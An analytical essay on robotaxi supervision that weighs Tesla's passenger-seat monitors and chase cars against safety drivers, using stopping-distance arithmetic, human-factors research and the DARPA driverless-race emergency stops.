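In June 2025, Koopman proposed a relevant test, although he was writing about remote staff and did not discuss chase cars. He asked who has to notice that something is going wrong. A person who only answers the car's calls for help is a remote assistant, like those at other American robotaxi companies. If the person must notice problems the car has missed and step in, the car is, in Koopman's words, "a supervised vehicle rather than an autonomous one".

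Tesla therefore could not claim both that its robotaxi rides were fully unsupervised and that the crews following them provided full protection. If the crews watched the road for the whole trip and could stop the car ahead, they were a safety measure, but the rides were supervised. If they only gathered data, "unsupervised" was accurate, but the crews did little to protect anyone in the robotaxi's path.

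A supporter might say that the crews were a precaution and that the software did not depend on them, just as a test driver may sit in a prototype designed to run alone. That is a reasonable description of a test, and it is more or less what Electrek thought Tesla should have said. Electrek conceded that the chase cars were probably a temporary testing measure, but objected to what the announcement implied.

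Koopman also rejected the idea that calling an empty car's trips "tests" makes them less dangerous. Without a driver in the car, any driving mistake can cause a crash. He worried most about pedestrians and scooter riders, who have no airbags or crumple zones. For them, the launch effectively happens when the car first drives with no one inside, whatever the company announces.

### What the charge of theatre leaves out

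The best evidence against "pure theater" is an incident in July 2025, three weeks after the Austin launch. Tegtmeyer said that his robotaxi tried to drive over a railway crossing as a train approached, and that the observer had to stop the car until the train passed. He is an enthusiast for the service and has no evident motive to invent a failure of its software. Fortune (2025) quoted Elias Martinez, who runs a tracker of Tesla's driving software, as saying that the near accident proved the service was nowhere near safe enough to go without monitors. The incident also shows that a person in the passenger seat can prevent a terrible crash. A safety driver would presumably have stopped the car too, so the incident does not justify the choice of seat, but it does rule out the idea that the observer was there only for show.

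Some critics accept this distinction. A column in The Royal Gazette from the week of the launch said that where the employee sat made "little practical difference" if he or she could still stop the vehicle or reach across to the wheel, but that the position mattered because of what Musk had spent years promising. Templeton disagreed about the practical difference, because he thought most people would consider the passenger seat less safe, but he too said Tesla was right not to launch with nobody aboard.

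Tesla's later decisions also suggest that it cared about more than appearances. Gizmodo reported that in September 2025 Tesla moved its Austin monitors from the passenger seat to the driver's seat, giving up the image of an empty driver's seat that critics thought was the whole point. Tesla presumably had a practical reason for the move, which supports the critics' other claim, that the driver's seat is the better place for a supervisor.

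The chase cars are even harder to explain as a show. In June 2025, Templeton considered why Tesla had not used them for its launch, and wrote that a supervisor in a chase car "just looks goofy" and that the optics would not work. He did see a practical advantage, because the supervisor watches the road directly, without the delay of a data link. If Tesla had cared only about appearances in January 2026, it could have sent its cars out alone. Instead it used visible chase cars, which undercut its announcement within hours.

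Critics can reply that the chase cars also protected Tesla's image, because an injury in the first week would have ruined it. Templeton pointed out that severe collisions with pedestrians had ended two robotaxi programmes, and that Tesla knew it could not risk a mistake. But if the crews in the chase cars could stop a robotaxi, they could have protected pedestrians even if Tesla's motive was its reputation.

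The critics' case is weaker if they predict that Tesla could never do without people in or behind its cars. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* reported that in August 2026 all 170 Austin rides logged over two weeks had no monitor aboard, though Tesla does not disclose how often its remote staff step in. Their case is strongest on what Tesla told the public in January. Tesla could have said in its announcement that staffed cars were following the first rides. That would not have made the rides less safe, and it would have told investors and other road users that a person might still be supervising the car.

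## Whether a person in the passenger seat can stop a crash in time

An observer and a safety driver both have to recognise a failure and act before the car hits something, but the safety driver has a foot near the brake pedal. The difference between them therefore depends on how much longer the observer takes to act, how hard the car then brakes, and whether braking was the right response. Operators have published little on any of this, but riders' videos and Tesla's manuals show a good deal about the controls, and some of the rest can be estimated with simple arithmetic.

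### What each control makes the car do

A front passenger could easily reach Cruise's emergency switch near the gear shift. Hawkins (2020) did not report in *Cruise is now testing fully driverless cars in San Francisco* whether the switch braked fully, slowed the car gently in its lane or sent it to the kerb. Cruise's chief executive declined to tell him whether remote staff could take control, so outsiders could not know who would move a car that an observer had stopped in traffic.

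According to Not a Tesla App, both the monitor and riders in the back of a Tesla had an on-screen "Pull Over" button, which makes the car find a place to stop at the roadside, but only the monitor had "Stop in Lane", which stops it where it is.

Monitors kept a finger on the door button, which may have worked as a stop control without Tesla having to modify it. According to Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025), a manual for police and firefighters, the company designed the car to leave autonomous mode and park when a cabin door opens or a passenger's seat belt is unbuckled. However, the manual presents this as a way to keep a stationary car from moving off and does not describe what happens if a door opens at 30 mph.

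Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) describes the controls in the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. If a rider pulls the door lever fully upwards, the car ends the trip and stops in its lane "as soon as safely possible"; a light pull does not do this. A separate stop button between the ceiling lights only signals the car to pull over. If the Model Y worked the same way in 2025, the monitor's finger was on the strongest control in the passenger seat, but Tesla has published no braking rate for either car.

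Even less is known about the Chinese cars. Jia's *Baidu, Pony.ai Cleared to Test Robotaxis in a Beijing Suburb* reported that Pony.ai would keep a safety supervisor in the front passenger seat of its first four cars, but mentioned no controls for that person.

A second brake pedal on the passenger's side would have removed most of this uncertainty. Many driving schools add one to ordinary cars for the instructor, so the engineering is not an obstacle. The instructor can press it as hard as the situation requires and then release it, and it still works if the car's computer has frozen. Cruise said its observer had no standard driver controls, which seems to rule out a second pedal. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else* reported that a Tesla monitor could do nothing from the passenger seat except shut the car down. No report of the Beijing cars mentions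 a second pedal, though reporters may not have asked.

### How many metres the delay costs

The distance a car needs to stop has two parts. It travels at full speed while the person reacts, and then it slows down:

distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

Reaction times depend heavily on what the person expects. Green (2000) reviewed decades of braking experiments in *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* and concluded that drivers who know a signal is coming can move a foot from the accelerator to the brake in about 0.7 to 0.75 seconds. Drivers need about 1.25 seconds for a common but unexpected signal, such as brake lights ahead, and about 1.5 seconds when something suddenly enters their path. A safety driver covering the brake should react near the fast end of this range if they already suspect the car may make a mistake.

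There is no published delay for a robotaxi observer. It is reasonable to assume that a person whose finger already rests on a button takes the same 0.75 seconds as the safety driver. Someone who has to look down, find an icon on a touchscreen and tap it might need twice as long. Neither assumption includes the time the car takes to act on the command.

The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials, whose manual guides American road design, uses a braking rate of 3.4 metres per second squared, which most drivers find comfortable. A hard stop on dry asphalt reaches about 7. A safety driver can brake that hard, but when an observer triggers a stop, the vehicle brakes at whatever rate its engineers programmed.

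| Who stops the car | Delay | Braking | From 25 mph | From 40 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver, foot near the pedal | 0.75 s | Hard | 17 m | 36 m |
| Observer, finger on a button | 0.75 s | Hard | 17 m | 36 m |
| Observer, reaching for a touchscreen | 1.5 s | Hard | 26 m | 50 m |
| Observer, finger on a button | 0.75 s | Gentle | 27 m | 60 m |
| Observer, reaching for a touchscreen | 1.5 s | Gentle | 35 m | 74 m |

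At 40 mph, for example, the car travels 17.9 metres each second. It covers 13.4 metres in the 0.75 seconds the safety driver takes to react and another 22.8 metres under hard braking, for a total of about 36 metres.

On these assumptions, sitting in the passenger seat does not in itself lengthen the stopping distance. An observer with a finger on a button that brakes hard can stop the car as quickly as a safety driver, and perhaps slightly sooner, since a finger has less far to move than a foot. Using a touchscreen adds 8 metres to the stopping distance at 25 mph and 13 metres at 40 mph. A gentle programmed stop adds 9 metres at 25 mph and 24 metres at 40 mph. Each further tenth of a second between the tap and the brakes adds about 1.1 metres at 25 mph and 1.8 metres at 40 mph.

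Suppose a pedestrian walks out from behind a van 20 metres ahead of a car doing 25 mph, and the software does not respond. The safety driver stops the car with about three metres to spare. The observer who needs the touchscreen brakes too late, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 20 mph. At 40 mph, with a stationary car 40 metres ahead, the safety driver stops four metres short, while the observer's car hits it at 26 mph.

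At 25 mph, neither a safety driver nor a passenger-seat observer can do much if the pedestrian appears only 10 metres ahead. Even the safety driver has barely started to brake when the car hits the pedestrian at about 23 mph. With 40 metres of warning, the car stops in time in every row of the table. The choice of seat matters for hazards that first appear between about 17 and 35 metres ahead. A child running between parked cars, an opening car door and a cyclist swerving round a pothole often appear within this range.

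### Waiting to see whether the car will brake

The times in the table start when the person sees the hazard and is ready to act on it. In practice, a supervisor does not brake for every hazard, because the automated system handles nearly all of them. The supervisor has to wait long enough to tell that the system will not handle this one.

Suppose the car normally slows at the comfortable rate, so that at 40 mph it starts braking 47 metres before a stationary obstacle. A passenger who expects it to brake there learns that something is wrong only when it does not. A hard stop from 40 mph takes 23 metres, which leaves 24 metres, or about 1.35 seconds, to notice and act. At 25 mph, the passenger has only 9 metres, or about 0.85 seconds. In general, the time available is half the speed multiplied by (1/comfortable rate − 1/hard rate).

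The safety driver, at 0.75 seconds, is just in time in both cases, while the observer using a touchscreen is too late in both. If the stop control brakes only at the comfortable rate, the observer has no time to react, because the car should have started braking at the last point where a gentle stop would have worked. The programmed braking strength therefore matters more than the observer's reflexes, and none of the operators is known to have published it.

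A person may also wait too long even when there is plenty of time to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a car that steered and braked itself almost perfectly for about half an hour on a test track. The car then failed to respond to a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Twenty-one people crashed into the object, although they were looking at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the experimenters had told them about the system's limits. Many had expected the car to avoid the object.

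Those were ordinary drivers, and trained staff who have seen the software fail many times should be more suspicious of it. But all the participants had a brake pedal and more than a quarter still did not use it in time, so safety drivers would have this problem too. It is probably worse for observers, because their intervention is more drastic. An uneasy safety driver can brake briefly, see that the car had noticed the hazard, and hand control back. An observer who presses "Stop in Lane" leaves the car standing in the road with customers aboard, and so has more reason to hesitate. Supporters count this reluctance as a benefit for testing, but hesitating uses up some of the 0.85 seconds.

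### Attention over a whole shift

The arithmetic holds only if the person is watching. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, sat people in front of a clock-like dial for two hours and asked them to report when the pointer jumped twice its usual distance. They missed about one jump in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. Psychologists have since found the same decline in many other tasks.

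Mackworth's observers had a signal every few minutes, far more often than a good robotaxi needs help. If the software needs help once in 500 miles and a car drives 100 miles a day, an observer who works five days a week averages one real emergency a week. As the software improves, the observer gets less practice and has more reason to relax. Attention may drop less than it did for Mackworth's observers, because a street is more interesting than a dial and a robotaxi observer can ride shorter shifts or swap with a colleague, but no measurement from a robotaxi fleet shows how much less.

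The best figures on safety drivers come from reports that California required companies to file whenever a test driver took over or the system handed back control. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, found an average reaction time of 0.83 seconds in those reports, close to the assumption in the table. Drivers also reacted more slowly as they covered more miles, which the researchers took as a sign of growing trust. The companies timed their own staff, and in many of these events the system sounded an alert. A driver who has to notice a failure without an alert would probably take longer.

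Other research has found much longer takeover times, which critics sometimes apply to robotaxi staff. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control of a car doing 70 mph, with no emergency and no time pressure. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of about 4.5 seconds when they had no other task and 6 when they were reading. These people were not supposed to be watching the road. The results are a fair warning about an observer who has drifted off or is helping a passenger with a seat belt, but they do not describe one who is watching the road.

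Attention is therefore only a weak reason to prefer one seat over the other. Someone in the driver's seat may stay slightly more involved, with their hands near a steering wheel that moves, but both people are watching a system that rarely makes mistakes.

### Failures that give warning

Observers have stopped cars in time, but in the recorded cases the cars were moving slowly. Soon after the Austin launch, the Tesla investor Dave Lee filmed a robotaxi turning towards the kerb to drop him off as a UPS truck with its reversing lights on backed into the same space. The monitor tapped "Stop in Lane" on the touchscreen and the car halted before it hit the truck, Futurism reported. Teslarati called it the first true intervention by a monitor. The reports give no speed. If the car was doing 10 mph, an observer who needed 1.5 seconds to respond would have stopped it in about 8 metres, so a touchscreen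 was good enough.

The observer also had time to act in July 2025, when a robotaxi carrying Joe Tegtmeyer tried to drive across a railway crossing ahead of a train. In a post that Fortune reproduced, Tegtmeyer wrote that this was the only intervention in an otherwise "almost perfect" 42-minute ride. Crossing signals in the United States must give at least 20 seconds' warning before a train arrives, which is much longer than the times in the table. Someone watching the lights would know well before the car reached the rails that it should be slowing.

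In some failures, the hazard is visible long before the car's mistake is. The Next Web described a passenger's film of an Austin robotaxi driving through a line of plastic bollards that had stood there since at least February 2024. An observer in the front seat could have seen the bollards from far off, but would have assumed that the car had detected them too. The observer would have realised the mistake only when the car failed to steer away, perhaps a second before it hit them. A screen showing the car's planned path would give an earlier clue, if the observer were watching it instead of the road.

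When a pedestrian steps out close to the car, either the software brakes and the observer isn't needed, or it fails to brake and the observer is probably too late. Sudden failures are therefore unlikely to produce videos of an observer preventing a crash. This makes the incidents that became public a biased sample, and the successes among them cannot show how well an observer handles sudden failures.

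### When stopping is the wrong response

A stop control can make some emergencies worse. Suppose a car turns left at 10 mph across a 3.6-metre lane in front of an approaching lorry. The car needs about 1.9 seconds to get fully clear of the lane. If an observer decides to stop the car just as its bonnet enters the lane, and acts 0.75 seconds later, the car stops after 4.8 metres, about its own length, squarely across the lorry's path. An observer who took 1.5 seconds to act would stop it after about 8 metres, almost clear of the lane. The quicker reaction produces the worse result because the right action was to accelerate, which only someone with access to the pedals could do.

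An observer has even less margin for error at railway tracks. An observer who takes 1.5 seconds to react can stop a car travelling at 15 mph in about 13 metres. That is enough if they notice the danger 20 metres before the rails, but if they notice it at 10 metres, the front of the car stops three metres past the first rail. The observer then has to restart the system, get the passengers out or move to the driver's seat before the train arrives, whereas a safety driver could keep going or reverse.

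A monitor in the passenger seat needs time to move to the driver's seat. After the ride that a user known as Dirty Tesla took in late June 2025, his robotaxi struggled to leave a tight parking lot and seemed to back towards a parked car, he said. The monitor eventually got out, walked round and drove it away. Futurism's *The "Robo" Is Silent* noted that his video shows only the dark lot and the car's hazard lights. Tesla's manual for emergency crews describes two other ways to move a stopped car, but neither would help within a few seconds. A Tesla representative can move it remotely, or a uniformed responder can show identification to a camera on the door pillar and get access to the controls.

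After a collision, a car should usually stop in its lane rather than pull over. A Cruise car dragged a woman in San Francisco in 2023 because it pulled over after hitting her. According to Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi*, a car that detects a collision stops in its lane, but riders whose car is still moving after a collision should tap "Pull Over". A car that is still moving has probably not detected the collision, and if somebody is under it, pulling over could drag them too. A monitor with a "Stop in Lane" button is therefore better equipped for that case than a rider in the back seat.

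On fast roads, stopping can itself be dangerous. The Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH* describes a rider in Dallas who, in April 2026, filmed a robotaxi that had missed its exit, continued along a highway and tried to pull over while other cars passed at what he estimated was 80 to 90 mph. A message on the screen said that the car was looking for a safe place. A Tesla support agent came on the line, but the connection dropped within seconds. The software started the pull-over, but a person with only a stop control would have had no better option, because the car needed to keep up with traffic until the next exit.

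A driver travelling at 70 mph needs about 220 metres to stop for a stationary car in the lane ahead, assuming the 2.5-second reaction time and comfortable braking rate that American road engineers use. Tesla seems to recognise the problem, as its Cybercab guide warns that at high speed, such as on a highway, the door lever may make the car pull over instead of stopping at once.

### Reaching for the wheel

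An observer in the passenger seat is not well placed to steer but might still grab the wheel, as driving instructors sometimes do. This would help when stopping in the lane would take too long but a small turn would be enough, such as when a car drifts towards a cyclist on a narrow road.

Whether grabbing the wheel works in a robotaxi depends on the software. In Tesla's cars without monitors, the software reportedly ignores a tug. Tesla North's *Don't Touch the Wheel* (2026) describes a rider who tried it on film in January 2026. The screen told him not to touch the wheel, and the car seemed to pull over when he persisted. Zlatev's *First unattended Model Y robotaxi rides don't let passengers take over* (2026) also describes a car that pulls over after too many nudges. Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Rules* prohibit riders from sitting in the front-left seat or trying to control the car with the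 wheel or pedals.

Ignoring the steering wheel is a sensible defence against drunk or frightened passengers, but it would also prevent an observer from steering, and the car would keep its speed. Tesla may have set up the cars with monitors differently in 2025, since consumer versions of its software hand over control when the driver turns the wheel firmly. In that case, a tug at the wheel would have switched the system off and left the car with one hand on the wheel and nobody near the pedals.

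The instructor's example offers limited reassurance about passenger-seat observers, because an instructor who takes the wheel usually also has a brake pedal and a pupil who is trying to cooperate. The pupil also gives warning of mistakes by hesitating, looking the wrong way or gripping the wheel, whereas software often drives smoothly even while making a serious mistake.

### Tesla's driver's seat on the freeway

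On 1 September 2025 Tesla extended its Austin service to highways, and a rider on a highway trip that day posted that the car had a safety driver in the driver's seat and no logo. *Tesla Robotaxis in Austin get a driver in a legal sidestep* (McDee, 2025) quotes Tesla's explanation that monitors sat there only on trips that involved highway driving, "as a self-imposed cautious first step". *Tesla moves its robotaxi monitors to the driver's seat* (Burnett) reports the same reason. Gizmodo later described the move as a general one, but by Tesla's account it was limited to those trips.

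Tesla's decision to put the observer in the driver's seat on freeways is the clearest evidence that it considers a passenger-seat stop control worse than a steering wheel and pedals at 70 mph. Otherwise, it would have had little reason to give up the empty driver's seat in its riders' videos. Eleven days earlier, Tesla had written in its manual for emergency crews that the system was Level 4, could handle freeways, and would have no one in the driver's seat in autonomous mode. Its managers evidently did not want to rely on that description at first.

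Critics suggested that Tesla was responding to a new Texas law, Senate Bill 2807, which took effect on the same day and set stricter conditions for cars without a human driver. Electrek's *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat* argued that moving the employee behind the wheel let Tesla run the service as driver assistance and avoid having to qualify as Level 4. The date fits this explanation, but Tesla's statement implies that monitors on city trips stayed in the passenger seat. If the law had been the reason, Tesla would have needed to move them too. Both motives may have played a part, but the speed of the road explains more of what Tesla did.

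Tesla's freeway decision does not show that it thought the passenger seat unsafe in town. Electrek, a persistent critic, accepted that the arrangement "didn't add a ton of risk" while the cars kept to slower surface streets. The table also shows that the two seats can be equal at 25 mph if the control brakes hard. At 40 mph, though, a slow or weak control adds tens of metres to the stopping distance, and on a freeway stopping may not be safe at all. Tesla changed the seat at some point between city-street speeds and 70 mph, but the arithmetic gives reasons for concern well below 70 mph.

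### Trials that would settle it

An engineer could collect some of the missing numbers in an afternoon by driving each type of car on a closed track at 25 and 40 mph, pressing each stop control, and recording how long the car takes to start braking and how hard it brakes. Those measurements would show which row of the table applies to each control. Publishing them would not reveal how the software drives.

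Measuring people would take longer. A trial would need real observers and safety drivers, who would supervise a car on a track for at least two hours without incident before it failed to respond to a hazard. One group would sit in the driver's seat and three in the passenger seat, one with a button, one with a touchscreen and one with an instructor's brake pedal. The hazards should include a dummy stepping out at various distances and some cases, like the left turn, in which stopping is the mistake. Each person could take part only once, because they would be expecting a hazard the second time. If 30% of one group crashed and 50% of another, each group would need about 93 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Four groups would need about 370 people, which is a large experiment for a university but a small one for a company that plans to run thousands of cars.

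Tesla probably has much of the evidence already. According to its manual for emergency crews, it logs every exit from autonomous mode as an incident, and the car saves camera recordings from before and after a serious event. For each intervention, its engineers could calculate how many seconds remained before impact when the monitor acted. If nearly all the successful stops were made with at least three seconds left, monitors were catching slow failures, and we would still not know whether they can catch fast ones. If many were made with less than a second and a half left, observers can do more than this section's arithmetic suggests. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ keep crashing despite ‘safety monitors’* noted that Tesla has consistently refused to share its intervention rates, so outsiders do not know how many such stops there were.

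## What a chase vehicle can do in an emergency

A chase vehicle's crew can help prevent a crash if it has a radio link that makes the robotaxi brake. It can then do roughly what an observer does from the passenger seat, but with a poorer view and an extra delay. Without a link, the crew can do little until the robotaxi has already made a mistake. Tesla did not say whether the crew following its Austin cars in January 2026 had a link.

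A crew without a link still has a horn and a phone. The horn might alert a pedestrian, but the sound comes from behind the car that is about to hit them. A phone call has to reach someone in the remote operations centre who can find the right car on a screen and stop it. Even if that takes only five seconds, a robotaxi at 25 mph travels 56 metres in that time. The crew could also overtake and brake in front of the robotaxi, but this needs a clear lane and relies on the robotaxi's software, which already seems to be failing. Any of these might work if the robotaxi is crawling towards a flooded underpass, but none would help a child who runs out from between parked cars.

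### From the hazard to the brakes

If the chase crew can stop the robotaxi over a remote link, they first have to see the hazard, decide that the robotaxi will not deal with it, and press the control. The signal then has to reach the robotaxi, and the robotaxi has to brake.

The robotaxi blocks the chase crew's view of a strip of road that widens with distance. If the crew's eyes are 20 metres behind a robotaxi that is 1.9 metres wide, 4.8 metres long and too tall to see over, the hidden strip is about 4.3 metres wide (1.9 × 44.8 / 20) at a point 20 metres ahead of the robotaxi. That is wider than a 3.6-metre lane. The crew can see a pedestrian waiting at the kerb but, apart from glimpses through the robotaxi's windows, loses sight of them just before they step into its path. An observer in the robotaxi's front seat would have a clear view.

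The closer the chase car follows, the wider the strip of road that the robotaxi hides from its driver. From 10 metres behind, the hidden strip is 6.6 metres wide. From 40 metres, it is about 3.1 metres wide, but a gap that long leaves room for other drivers to pull in. To fill in the missing view, a company could send the robotaxi's camera feed to a screen in the chase car. The feed would lag slightly, and someone other than the driver would have to watch it.

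Some mistakes are easier to see from behind. *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (Guzman, 2023) describes an Austin cyclist, Robert Foster, who was behind a Cruise car when it drifted into the bike lane. He waited at the junction and within minutes saw two more Cruise cars turn into the same lane. A chase crew would have had much the same view. The crew could also tell from the robotaxi's brake lights whether it had begun to slow for a hazard they already knew about.

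At 25 mph, the crew has the same 0.85 seconds as an observer to notice that the car is not braking and to stop it. If the crew takes 0.75 seconds to decide and press a button, only 0.1 seconds remain for the signal to arrive and the brakes to respond. At 40 mph, about 0.6 seconds remain. A direct radio signal between two nearby cars could be quick enough. A command sent through a mobile network and a company's servers takes longer, sometimes much longer when the network is busy. At city speeds, a chase crew can at best match an observer with a finger on a button, and it will usually be slower.

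### When the two cars get separated

Any traffic light can separate a chase vehicle from its robotaxi. If the robotaxi crosses on amber and the chase vehicle waits through a 60-second red, the robotaxi may be 670 metres ahead at 25 mph when the light changes. If the chance of this were 5% at each light, the cars would be separated on about 40% of trips with ten lights. A van that pulls in between them can also block the crew's view of the robotaxi completely, even if the radio link still works.

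If a red light separates the chase vehicle from the robotaxi, the company has to choose what happens next. The chase crew could run the light, which endangers other people. The robotaxi could pull over and wait, which protects the public but delays the rider and may block a bus stop or cycle lane. Or the robotaxi could carry on alone, with nobody watching it from the road during that part of the trip.

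The same choice arises when the radio signal drops out. Engineers can make the robotaxi stop whenever it no longer receives a regular signal from the chase car. This guards against a dead transmitter, but a few seconds of interference under a bridge could leave the robotaxi standing in a live lane. If the link carries only a stop command, interference does not disturb the trip, but the crew may not discover that the link is dead until they press the control and nothing happens. As a compromise, the robotaxi can slow down at once and pull over if the signal does not return within a few seconds.

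### DARPA's wireless emergency stop

The idea of having a person with a stop switch follow a driverless vehicle is older than the robotaxi business. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, ran three races for driverless vehicles. The first two, in 2004 and 2005, were held in the desert, and the third, the 2007 Urban Challenge, was held on the streets of a disused air base.

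DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules* for the 2004 race required two kinds of radio stop. In a normal stop, the vehicle's own computer brought it to a halt and its systems stayed on, so that it could continue when staff released it. A disable stop shut down the engine and whatever else was necessary. It was used for vehicles that the judges had disqualified and when the normal stop failed, as it might if the computer was at fault. Each vehicle also needed a stop button on the outside that a person could press while it moved at walking pace. DARPA supplied the radio equipment, and only its own staff could command a radio stop.

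In the 2005 race, a control vehicle with an emergency stop followed each entrant. According to DARPA's report to Congress (2006), its crew or the command centre could stop the entrant if they judged that a dangerous situation was developing. Staff had tested the stop on each vehicle before it attempted the qualifying course. During the race, they halted one truck, TerraMax, at sunset, about 80 miles into the 132-mile route, to protect the crew following it.

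The best record of what such stops achieve comes from a 2007 race in which 11 robots shared the course with human-driven cars. The driver of each chase vehicle could "Pause" or "Disable" the robot ahead. *The MIT – Cornell Collision and Why it Happened*, by Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, lists seven collisions and close calls between robots, based on the race webcast and the vehicles' own data.

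| Time into race | What happened | DARPA's Pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 h | Cornell's robot pulled out to pass a queue and met two oncoming robots in turn | Sent before any contact |
| 1 h 30 min | Ben, from Pennsylvania, moved into the lane where another robot had stopped | Stopped Ben in time |
| 2 h | Team CarOLO's robot turned across the path of MIT's | Sent after MIT's robot began its own emergency stop |
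| 3 h | The same two robots collided | Sent after contact |
| 4 h | MIT's robot swerved to avoid Virginia Tech's | None |
| 4 h 30 min | Cornell's and MIT's robots collided | Reached MIT's robot 0.4 seconds before contact |
| 5 h 20 min | MIT's robot turned across Ben's path | None reported |

A Pause clearly prevented one collision and probably helped in the first incident. In the other five incidents, the robots resolved the situation themselves or the command came too late to help.

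MIT's robot recorded the timing of its collision with Cornell's. It was moving at about 2 metres per second, a fast walk, when its planning software ran out of safe paths and began an emergency stop 0.55 seconds before contact. DARPA's Pause arrived 0.15 seconds later, so the human command added almost nothing. MIT's robot hit Cornell's at 1.5 metres per second and came to rest 0.75 seconds afterwards. Even at that speed, it halted 1.15 seconds after the Pause. Cornell's robot had already been stopping, reversing and lurching forward at the junction, but to intervene sooner, staff would have had to decide that this was dangerous and not just clumsy.

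Oren (2007), in *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007*, reported that the 12-ton TerraMax sat motionless for 20 minutes during a parking task, a long warning, before it suddenly accelerated, jumped a kerb and headed for a building. According to DARPA, the truck stopped moments before it would have gone in. Neither account makes clear whether the chase crew or the command centre stopped it.

### Why a closed course is easier than a city

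When race control called an "all pause" in DARPA's 2007 race, Oren wrote, the human-driven cars stopped along with the robots. A robotaxi's chase crew can stop only the robotaxi, while the traffic around it keeps moving. The drivers of the other cars in 2007 were professionals with race seats, safety cages and radios, and the winning robot averaged about 14 mph. In a city, the people around a robotaxi have not agreed to take part and may not know that it has no driver.

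Stopping a robot also carried little penalty, because officials in 2005 did not count pauses against its time (Los Angeles Times, 2005). A robotaxi crew in traffic has the same reasons to hesitate as an observer does.

Stopping a robot could cause new problems, even on a closed course. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) describes a robot that staff paused so that a recovery truck could pass. When it tried to start again, a football-sized rock kept it from moving. In 2007, staff paused one robot so that a faster one, Ben, could overtake it. Ben's software could not handle a stopped vehicle in the lane Ben had to move into, so staff had to pause Ben as well to prevent a crash.

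The race crews also had good reason to stay alert, because their robots failed often. McBride, Ivan and colleagues (2008), two of whom had served in chase crews in 2004, estimated in *A Perspective on Emerging Automotive Safety Applications* that robots of that period went about 100 miles between significant failures. At that rate, a crew following a robot for 60 miles had about a 45% chance of seeing it fail. A robotaxi that met Brad Templeton's standard of 500,000 miles without help, driving 100 miles a day, would give its crew about one emergency every 14 years. A company would remove the chase car long before then, but the crew's attention would probably fade well before the car was removed.

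### The first minute after a failure

Once a robotaxi has stopped or hit something, the radio link matters much less and the crew's distance from the car matters more. The chase driver can stop behind the robotaxi with hazard lights on to give approaching drivers more warning. A colleague can then walk to the robotaxi, get into the driver's seat and move it, which might take a trained person a minute from about 20 metres away. This works only if the robotaxi has a steering wheel and pedals, which Tesla's Cybercab lacks, and if the software lets an employee take control. Otherwise the crew has to wait for remote driving or a tow truck.

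Cars without a crew nearby have blocked streets for much longer. In 2022, more than six Cruise robotaxis stopped together on a San Francisco street and held up traffic for a few hours until employees came to move them, according to Automotive Fleet. Guzman described a video from January 2023 of six Cruise cars that had stopped at a junction for 20 minutes, and a Waymo car that blocked another junction until staff moved it. On a lane that carries 600 vehicles an hour, a 20-minute blockage holds up about 200 vehicles and a one-minute blockage about 10. If a group of robotaxis with chase cars stopped at once, though, the crews would first have to untangle twice as many vehicles.

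Riders could also turn to the chase crew for help. The Christian Science Monitor's *A robotaxi, a collision, and the bumpy road to an AI future* includes a passenger's account of a Cruise car that pulled into the opposite lane to pass a double-parked car, then stopped in front of an oncoming fire engine. She and her friend had to call an operator through the car. A chase crew could have spoken to the firefighters and perhaps driven the robotaxi out of the way.

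Police and fire crews have had similar trouble. When San Francisco police stopped a Cruise car with nobody aboard in 2022, an officer had to contact the company's staff. Cruise told Fortune (2022) that it had given the police a dedicated phone number. Less than a year later, firefighters broke the front window of a Cruise car to keep it from driving into a fire scene. A chase vehicle's crew at the scene could have answered the officer's questions in the first case and tried to secure the car in the second before firefighters broke the window.

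After an injury, the crew can call an ambulance, give first aid and keep the robotaxi from moving. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman 20 feet, which would take about 2.7 seconds at 5 mph. A crew that had seen her fall and had a stop link might have shortened the drag. But a crew following behind can't see a person under the front of a robotaxi, and might have mistaken the movement for an ordinary pull-over.

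A camera in the chase car can film the robotaxi's brake lights, its position in the lane and the behaviour of drivers around it. The crew can also ask witnesses for their names before they leave. Investigators would find both useful, although the company controls the footage.

A roadside team can do nearly everything a chase crew can, but it arrives later. A team ten minutes away can cover many robotaxis, because most breakdowns can wait that long, while a chase crew covers only one. The chase crew costs more and arrives about nine minutes sooner. That time matters most when someone is hurt, when the robotaxi is blocking an ambulance, or when it has stopped just beyond a bend. It matters very little on a quiet street at night.

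### Risks that the second car adds

The chase car can hit the robotaxi. Suppose both are travelling at 25 mph with 10 metres between them, and the robotaxi brakes hard for no visible reason, as one of Tesla's did on the first day in Austin. A chase driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes equally hard stops about 1.6 metres short. One who takes 1.5 seconds runs into the back of the robotaxi at about 22 mph. A 20-metre gap prevents this and improves the view, but makes it easier for another driver to come between the two cars.

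If the crew commands the stop, the chase vehicle's driver at least knows that the robotaxi is about to slow down, unless a colleague presses the control without warning. The driver may then learn of the stop from the robotaxi's brake lights, so the crew needs a rule about who presses the control and who announces it.

Two cars that must stay together also need more room than one. A gap in oncoming traffic long enough for the robotaxi to turn left may close before the chase car can follow. The chase driver then has to choose between losing the robotaxi and taking a gap that a careful driver would refuse. On a two-lane road, a driver who overtakes one of the cars must pass both or squeeze in between them. If the robotaxi stops in the wrong place and needs to reverse, the chase car may be in the way.

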